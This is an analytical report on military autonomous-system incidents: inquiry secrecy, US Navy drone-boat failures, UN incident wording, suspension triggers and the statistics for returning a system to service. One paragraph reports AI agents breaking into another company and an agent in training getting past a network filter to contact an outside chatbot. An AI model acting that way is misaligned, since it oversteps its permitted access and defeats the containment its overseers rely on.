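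An inquiry may not find the cause of an incident when data are missing. A Predator disappeared in the Middle East or a neighbouring region in September 2017 after its satellite link failed. Investigators lacked the evidence to determine why, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM*.

### Protected testimony and the public record

The US Air Force normally runs two inquiries into a serious aircraft accident. A safety board works first, to prevent a repeat. It can promise witnesses that the Air Force won't use their statements to discipline them, and it keeps those statements and its own analysis confidential. A separate accident inquiry then receives the recorded data and physical evidence but has to interview witnesses again. It publishes its report, as with the *Abbreviated Accident Investigation* into the August 2025 Reaper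 loss.

The promise is needed because admitting to having ignored a warning may end a pilot's career, even though it may save someone else's life. The US Supreme Court accepted the need for such confidentiality in 1984, when it let the Air Force withhold witness statements from manufacturers that an injured pilot had sued. British service inquiries rely on a related rule that generally stops prosecutors from using a witness's evidence against that witness in a military trial.

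Critics object that this hides responsibility, and a 2019 Reaper inquiry gives them some support. The people who knew most about the engine worked for the aircraft's manufacturer, General Atomics, and the Air Force office that managed the aircraft. The rule barred them from helping the public investigators because they had already seen protected safety material. *MQ-9 Crash Caused by Faulty Engine Design*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that this delayed the inquiry.

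Secrecy also goes well beyond witness statements. The Air Force did not disclose the September 2023 loss of a $26.1 million Reaper until its report came out, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024). A Washington Post investigation, published in HeraldNet as *More U.S. military drones crashing than ever as new problems emerge*, counted 20 large Air Force drones destroyed or badly damaged in one year and accused the Pentagon of concealing the extent of the problem.

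Testimony still seems worth protecting, because investigators have no other way to learn what a person was thinking. The protection shouldn't extend to logs, software versions or test results, which will be the same whether or not anyone fears punishment. As software takes over more decisions, these records make up more of the evidence, and the case for keeping most of an inquiry secret weakens. Some data will remain classified because an enemy could exploit it, but investigators can at least share it with other users who have clearance.

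Crews need the lessons more than the public does. *Road to Wings* teaches pilots about Reaper mishaps since 2009. It draws mostly on unprotected sources and omits dates and places. Its ten cases include bad landings, stalls and a lightning strike, but none is about a drone that flew away from its operators. The handbook shows how a rare loss of control can be left out of a collection built around crashes, but it is a selection for trainees and doesn't show that the Air Force learned nothing from the 2009 case.

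### A proposed American repository

A Senate committee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving autonomous weapons and military AI, according to Arms Control Today. Whether an event counted as an incident would then depend on how the machine behaved, so the Reaper case would have qualified even if the aircraft had landed safely, provided the law covered remotely piloted aircraft. The draft would also require systems to record target-selection data and logic. Without those records, most entries would contain little information about the cause.

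The repository will be useful only if people report to it. Civil aviation offers a tested model. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses for the American aviation regulator, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA does not enforce the rules, so pilots have less reason to fear reporting to it. People would have more reason to fear reporting to a military repository run by the office that buys the weapons, because each report might delay that office's own programme.

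### What the UN paragraph leaves out

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 has one paragraph on incidents. States "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigation, reporting and appropriate action when the use of these weapons may have violated humanitarian law. The mechanisms need only be internal, so a government doesn't have to disclose anything. The paragraph also sets no deadline and doesn't specify who should receive a report.

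This paragraph of the draft would not clearly require an investigation of the Patriot, Lohatla or Reaper incidents, even if the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon covered all these systems. Both Patriot shootings in 2003 killed members of the battery's own coalition, which does not normally violate humanitarian law. The Lohatla gun killed soldiers in an exercise, outside any armed conflict, and the 2009 Reaper incident harmed nobody.

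The trigger is also circular, because it can take an investigation to establish whether an incident may involve violations. If an autonomous drone hits an ambulance, investigators need its logs to learn whether a commander ignored a known risk, an enemy spoofed the drone's navigation or a classifier failed in dust. Yet a government that decides at the start that no violation was possible has no duty under the paragraph to investigate. A cautious lawyer could read "may involve violations" broadly enough to require at least a first inquiry into any strike on civilians. That is the better reading, but it still leaves out near misses.

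The wording is narrow because a duty to investigate every malfunction would extend to weapons testing and military secrets. As written, the paragraph adds little to the duties states already accept to suppress violations of humanitarian law. A middle course would require an internal investigation whenever a weapon exceeded its authorised limits or failed to respond to a stop command, whether or not anyone suspected a violation. Governments could keep the technical findings secret and still confirm that they had investigated.

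The December wording may have been superseded. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists another version from June 2026, draft reports from July and September, and a final report, which the experts adopted by consensus, according to a UN transcript. The final report is therefore the text to cite for the wording agreed in September.

### Telling another government

Internal reports would not have helped Tajikistan in 2009 if the fighter had missed and Tajik air defences had faced an armed American drone with nobody in control. They would have needed to know the drone's position, speed, remaining fuel and weapons, and whether the United States objected to their shooting it down.

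Governments have made agreements for similar dangers. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on procedures, including ways to communicate, for cases in which one side's forces accidentally entered the other's territory. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The United States and China moved closer to such an arrangement in September 2026, when a channel for AI incidents was announced. How useful the channel would be in a case like the Reaper's depends on whether it covers military systems and connects officers who can act at once.

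Speed matters because a drone flying at 300 km/h reaches a border 50 km away in ten minutes. Diplomats meeting the following week could help explain an accident, but they would be too late to prevent a mistaken response. The two sides would need duty officers available at all hours, a short message agreed beforehand, and regular practice.

A government also has reasons not to warn a rival that it has lost control of a weapon. The warning reveals the failure and tells the rival where to capture the weapon. The rival may also suspect that the reported accident is cover for an attack or a spying flight. A message limited to position, course, endurance and whether the system is armed gives away little that radar would not soon show, so there is a strong case for sending one when an armed system is about to cross a border. Most governments would probably say nothing about an unarmed stealth drone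 already deep inside a rival's airspace.

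## When should an incident suspend a system, and what should let it return?

In May 2025 the US Navy was launching 30 drone boats in an exercise when boats began to reject their operators' inputs and drop to idle. They became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed boats ashore through the night until 9 a.m. Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes this account from a November 2025 Wall Street Journal article. Two more drone-boat tests went wrong over the next two months, and boats of two different models collided in the second. The Navy kept testing, and by July 2026 American forces had used both models in operations against Iran.

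### Three failures in three months

The boats in May ran Lattice, autonomy software made by Anduril. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company acknowledged a software fault had left several uncrewed vessels needing a tow to shore, and said the fault was gone before testing resumed. The event and its general cause are therefore well supported, though "several" boats may be far fewer than 30. The degree of danger is disputed. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

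On 23 June a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a California harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a preliminary Navy finding that the drone had received an "inadvertent command".

Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), another blog post, reproduces a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The drone was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot speedboat built by BlackSea Technologies and running autonomy software from L3Harris. Crews were supposed to keep the software off until the boats were well out to sea, but an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released the lock. The software then steered to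 keep the drone 80 metres from every other object while the drone was still roped to the support boat in front. The drone swerved from side to side until the support boat capsized, then headed back towards the captain in the water. Another towboat captain steered in between, and a third crew pulled the man out. The episode lasted about three minutes.

The 80-metre rule, which made sense in open water, made the drone dangerous under tow. The captain was closest to the danger but could not override the rule.

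In July a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix its software, another drone boat hit its side, went over its deck and crashed back into the water, as videos obtained by Reuters show. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat from the footage as a Saronic Corsair and the moving one as a GARC. At 22 knots, a speed BlackSea advertises for it, a GARC covers 340 metres in 30 seconds, which leaves people busy with a software fault little time to notice it coming.

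A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July incidents both came from software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. The Navy does not appear to have published a full investigation.

The May exercise had shown that a stalled drone boat endangers vessels around it. If the organisers of later tests had stopped every nearby boat as soon as one stalled, the July collision would probably not have happened.

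### What stopped and what carried on

After the June accident, the group running the training immediately held a safety stand-down (a halt in which everyone reviews procedures) and began adding safety steps. According to Manson, the drone boats also gained a physical button that blocks accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. The July test went ahead within weeks.

After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, two people told Reuters. It is not publicly known whether L3Harris software controlled either boat in July, and the company stands by its product. The Pentagon also put the Navy's drone-boat buying office under review, according to four people.

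A paused contract is weaker than a suspension because it can halt one supplier's work but doesn't keep any boat in harbour. No public source reports an order to take all GARCs out of use. BlackSea was building dozens a month that summer and had delivered more than 100 by August.

The tests were part of Replicator, a $1 billion effort to buy thousands of drones. DroneXL's *Pentagon AI drone program faces major setbacks* (2025), summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Pentagon moved Replicator soon afterwards to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to speed it up. It also mentions a BlackSea boat that went adrift when its steering failed.

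By March 2026, uncrewed GARC boats had spent more than 450 hours on patrols supporting the campaign against Iran and covered over 2,200 nautical miles, according to Reuters' *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (2026). In the same period, another GARC became inoperable during a failed test in the Middle East. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that three Corsairs struck a maintenance site at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base, and that the GARC's first live-fire exercise followed on 17 July. Ceder's *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026) reports that the Navy ordered 30 larger uncrewed vessels from three companies in September, at around $40 million each.

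The patrols are some evidence that the GARC had become more reliable, but less than the totals suggest. The Pentagon did not claim that the boats ran without failure for those 450 hours. Even if they had, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below one in 150 hours. The boats averaged about five knots, so the patrols also provide little evidence of how the boats behave at high speed near other vessels.

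### How much of the fleet should stop?

A software fault is present in every boat that runs the same version, whereas a worn steering cable affects only one. The same conditions can trigger the fault in many boats at once, as apparently happened in May.

Suppose a fleet has 200 boats with identical software, crews activate each boat twice a day, and a fault appears once in 1,000 activations. The expected number of failures is

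200 × 2 × 1/1,000 = 0.4 a day

or four during a ten-day inquiry. The chance of getting through the ten days without a failure is e^(−4), about 2%.

The table compares ways of limiting that exposure if the fault lies in one function, such as automatic station-keeping, that crews use in a tenth of activations.

| What stops for ten days | Expected failures | Activations lost, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
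| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| The boat that failed | 3.98 | 20 |
| A unit of 20 boats | 3.6 | 400 |
| The faulty function, in every boat | 0 | 400 |
| The software version, after a day spent reinstalling an older one | 0 from this fault | 400 |
| The whole fleet | 0 | 4,000 |

Stopping one unit loses as many activations as switching off the faulty function in every unit, but it removes only a tenth of the risk. Commanders may still prefer it, because an accident seems like a problem with the unit involved. Going back to an older version can work well too, unless that version has faults that the update fixed.

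On the first day, though, nobody may know which function is faulty, so it is safer to suspend widely at first and narrow the suspension as evidence arrives. In the June case, that could have meant halting all towing of drone boats with autonomy software aboard, then resuming it for each boat once it had the new button.

The fault rate is also uncertain at this stage. If a fleet has had one failure in 1,000 activations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. At the higher rate, ten more days of normal use would produce about 22 failures, rather than the four expected at the observed rate.

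### What does stopping cost?

A suspended fleet no longer protects anyone. Suppose the 200 boats guard a harbour, and one failure in 20 kills someone. Keeping them in service for ten days would kill an expected 0.2 people. Suppose the patrols also stop one attack per 2,000 activations, and each attack would kill three people. Suspending the boats for those ten days would let through an expected two attacks, which would kill six people.

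On those invented figures, the boats should keep patrolling. If crewed boats could replace them and stop 97% of the attacks, the loss from suspension would fall to 0.18 lives, and suspending would be slightly better. If the drones were armed and one failure in four killed ten people, the loss from continuing would be ten lives, and the fleet should stop even without a replacement. The length of the inquiry doesn't change which option is better, because both losses grow with the number of activations missed, but a wrong choice loses more lives when the inquiry is longer.

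Suspending a system during a test or an exercise takes away almost no protection, so the case for a wide suspension was strong in the 2025 drone-boat trials. The Pentagon stood to lose time instead. Replicator had an August deadline for delivering thousands of drones, but it delivered hundreds.

### Who should be able to order a suspension?

An operator can stop one machine in seconds but may know nothing about failures in other units. A commander knows what protection a unit would lose if the system stopped, but also wants the mission to succeed. A safety authority has no mission to complete and can compare reports from the whole fleet, but it needs time and depends on units reporting through the right channel. The buyer controls contracts and software updates, so the Defense Innovation Unit could act against a supplier more easily than against boats the Navy already had.

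All of them should be able to stop something, but few should be able to restart it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the accident, while a mistaken stop usually causes hours of delay. The June accident is also a reason to give people beside the machine a physical way to stop it, such as a cut-off that a towboat captain can trigger from the wheel.

According to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Launches Robotic, Autonomous Systems Warfighting Center*, a Navy portfolio manager appointed in August 2026 has sole authority over the buying, requirements, budgets, technical standards and fielding of robotic systems. The manager could therefore suspend a whole fleet quickly. But the manager is also responsible for delivering the fleet, and a long suspension would look like a failure to deliver.

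The Navy's new centre for testing these systems answers to Fleet Forces Command, while the portfolio manager answers to the official acting as under secretary of the Navy, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center*. That separation would make the centre a better judge than the portfolio manager of when a suspended system is ready to return. The centre's announced duties include testing and tactics but not the power to suspend systems.

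A larger reorganisation could merge the roles again. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command with some of the powers of a separate armed service. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for talks with Congress about those powers by the end of the year. The memo sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a target of 1 October for the command to begin operating. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act.

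If this command both buys drones and directs their use, it will have two reasons to keep a doubtful system running. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns safety or suspension. Congress could use the talks to give someone outside the command the power to ground a fleet.

### What should trigger a suspension, and how long should it last?

An automatic trigger suspends a system whenever a listed event occurs, so nobody has to argue for stopping or take the blame for it. This matters when a programme is late. The threshold is hard to choose, because a fleet of 200 boats would rarely leave harbour if any fault suspended all of them.

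Counting failures can help distinguish bad luck from a rise in the failure rate. Suppose officials have accepted a rate of 1 in 1,000, or 0.4 failures a day across the fleet. Two or more failures would then occur by chance on about one day in 16. Three or more would occur on about three days a year, so suspending the fleet after three failures in a day would cause about three needless suspensions a year. If a bad update raised the rate to 1 in 100, the fleet would reach that threshold on about three days out of four.

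Suspending a system only after repeated incidents is suitable for minor faults, but one incident should be enough if a machine moves towards people without orders or a weapon picks a wrong target.

A suspension can end on a fixed date or when a condition is met. A fixed date keeps an inquiry from dragging on, but the system returns even if nobody has found the fault. A condition with no deadline avoids this, but may leave a useful system idle for months because no official wants to sign the release. A workable combination is an automatic suspension of, say, 72 hours, after which the safety authority must either lift it or tell everyone who uses the system the conditions for its return.

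OpenAI made both kinds of choice with its AI models in 2026. After its software agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Unlike the August pause, which covered one activity for a set time, the September pause was far broader and was to last until OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition OpenAI itself would judge. A military safety authority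 outside the programme would be a more credible judge, but it would also have to weigh the protection lost while a system was suspended.

### What evidence should let a system return?

If investigators never find the cause, they can only run the system and count. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 failure-free trials, the same number as for the scattered mines. A system with exactly that rate would pass them all only about 5% of the time:

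(1 − 1/1,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.05

If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700, and with two failures to about 6,300.

The full fleet in the example would complete 3,000 activations in eight days, but it is suspended. Ten test boats activated twice a day would need 150 days. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand launches from one calm harbour would mostly repeat the same test, and might never include the wave height, radio traffic or nearby boats that set off the original fault.

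Showing that a repair works takes much less testing when the cause is known. Suppose testers recreate the conditions and the old software fails in half the attempts. If the fault were still there, the new software would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten attempts in a row. For the June accident, testers could repeatedly send the accidental command to a boat with the new button and check that the autonomy software stays off. This would be strong evidence about that command, but not about the steering or a different message that starts the engine.

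#### Does a software change restart the count?

Strictly, it does, because the earlier trials tested a different version. Developers object that software updated every two weeks would then never complete 3,000 trials, and that crews would be stuck with old faults while they waited. The objection is reasonable for small fixes. If a programmer changes the colour of a warning on the operator's screen, 2,000 earlier trials of the engine controls still provide some evidence about the new version.

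A reasonable rule would restart the trial count for the function that changed and for everything that shares its data, processor or commands. Trials of a physically separate weapon cut-off could carry over. A retrained neural network should start again, because retraining can alter its behaviour in situations the developers did not intend to affect. Anyone who claims that a part is unaffected should have to justify the claim before the new trials begin, so that the results cannot bias it.

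Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a faulty system passes by luck. A version that fails on average once in 1,000 activations has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials. If developers submit ten equally faulty versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The authority deciding whether to return the system to service should therefore see the results of every attempt, including the versions that failed.

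#### What can simulation add?

A computer can simulate 100,000 launches overnight and vary the timing of messages in ways no test crew could manage. Simulation is the best way to look for rare timing faults like the one reported in the 2010 Fire Scout incident. Engineers can also connect the boat's real computer to simulated sensors and radio messages to test the actual software without risking a towboat.

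But a simulator contains only the hazards that someone thought to include. One that modelled open water without tow ropes could have run the 80-metre rule a million times without a capsize. Simulated launches therefore shouldn't count equally with real ones towards the 3,000. Before relying on a simulator, investigators should check that it reproduces the incident with the old software, because if it can't, a clean result with the new software is little evidence that the problem is fixed.

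### The V-22's conditional return

Armed forces often let a system return before they have complete evidence. The V-22 Osprey is a crewed aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. On 29 November 2023, a US Air Force Osprey crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people on board. A week later, the American services grounded all of their roughly 400 Ospreys.

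Naval Air Systems Command, which manages the aircraft for the services, let them fly again on 8 March 2024. Officials said they knew which part had failed but were still investigating why. They relied on extra inspections, new maintenance rules and changes to emergency procedures, and kept the aircraft within 30 minutes' flight of a suitable airfield. In August the Air Force's accident report traced the crash to a cracked gear in the left gearbox and faulted the crew for flying on after repeated warnings of metal chips in the oil.

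In November 2024 a gear failed on another Osprey in New Mexico, and its crew landed safely. The services paused flights again in December, then let them resume about two weeks later with tighter limits on aircraft whose gearboxes had few flying hours. The measures that accompanied the March return had therefore left the cause in place, although they had made a failure more survivable if the crew got a warning and had somewhere close to land.

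The same approach could suit an uncrewed system whose faults develop gradually. A drone boat returning from suspension might operate unarmed, in daylight and within reach of a recovery vessel. Each activation would add to the count, and a failure under these limits could do little harm. But 500 activations without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 170, so officials should lift the limits in stages.

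Software seldom gives a warning of failure the way metal chips in oil do. The towed GARC went from idle to full movement after a single message, and staying near a harbour would have made that failure worse. Restrictions have to fit the hazard. A boat that may start by itself needs to be kept away from people, while one that may stall needs to stay out of shipping lanes.

The Navy also had a substitute for some of the Osprey's work during the grounding, using older C-2 Greyhound aircraft to carry supplies to its carriers. A force that retires its crewed boats as the drones arrive will find it much harder to ground the drones.

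### Automatic rules or commanders' judgement in war?

Commanders have good reasons to resist automatic suspensions in war. They know how close the enemy is and whether crewed units can take over. An enemy who learned that three failures in a day would suspend a fleet of boats could also try to cause them, perhaps by jamming the boats in a way that looks like a software fault.

Leaving the decision to each commander is also dangerous when every unit shares the same software. In the example fleet, a commander who keeps 20 boats running for a day accepts only 0.04 expected failures, or about one chance in 25. That may be a sensible risk for one commander to take, but if all ten do the same, the fleet is back to 0.4 expected failures a day and the suspension has no effect. No single commander can see the total, so someone has to track all the exceptions and be able to refuse more.

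A workable rule for war would keep the automatic triggers for suspension but let a commander override one for up to 24 hours, within that commander's own unit, if stopping the system would expose people to attack. The commander would record the reason and report it at once to the safety authority, which could extend or cancel the override. As with mishap reports, an unexplained failure should still be counted when jamming is only suspected. The exact thresholds should stay secret.

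Planners should write and rehearse post-incident restrictions in advance. Commanders improvised one between the two Patriot shootings in 2003, and it left the dangerous automatic mode switched on.

The table lists a proposed first response for each type of incident. These responses are meant for the first day, and investigators can narrow or widen them later.

| Incident | First response | Reason, from the cases |
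|---|---|---|
| A machine loses contact, follows its plan and reconnects | Log it and continue | The 2010 Fire Scout became dangerous only when it abandoned its return routine |
| One machine breaks down with nobody nearby | Withdraw it and inspect several others | A GARC adrift with failed steering could have a worn part or a shared fault, and inspection can tell them apart |
| A machine stalls while others are moving nearby | Stop every machine in the area until crews have removed it | In July 2025 a GARC hit a stalled Corsair while officials worked on the software |
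| Several machines reject orders together | Suspend the software version across the fleet, or go back to an older one | In May 2025 a software fault disabled several boats in one exercise |
| A machine moves or changes mode when nobody intended it to | Suspend that function in the whole fleet and keep people clear | In June 2025 one accidental message set off a towed boat, and other boats accepted such messages until they had the new button |
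| A machine leaves its area and its return plan fails | Ground every machine of that type | The Navy grounded all six Fire Scouts, any of which could have had the same software fault |
| A part fails and kills people, and the rest of the fleet has the same part | Ground the fleet, then return it with limits | A second Osprey gear failed after the first grounding ended |
| A weapon attacks, or begins to attack, a wrong target | Stop automatic attacks throughout the force and require approval for each one | A partial restriction on Patriot did not prevent a second fatal shooting eleven days after the first |

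The last response is the hardest to carry out in war, because it would take away Patriot's automatic mode during missile raids. Commanders could close sectors to friendly aircraft, starting with the most threatened, and keep automatic mode there.
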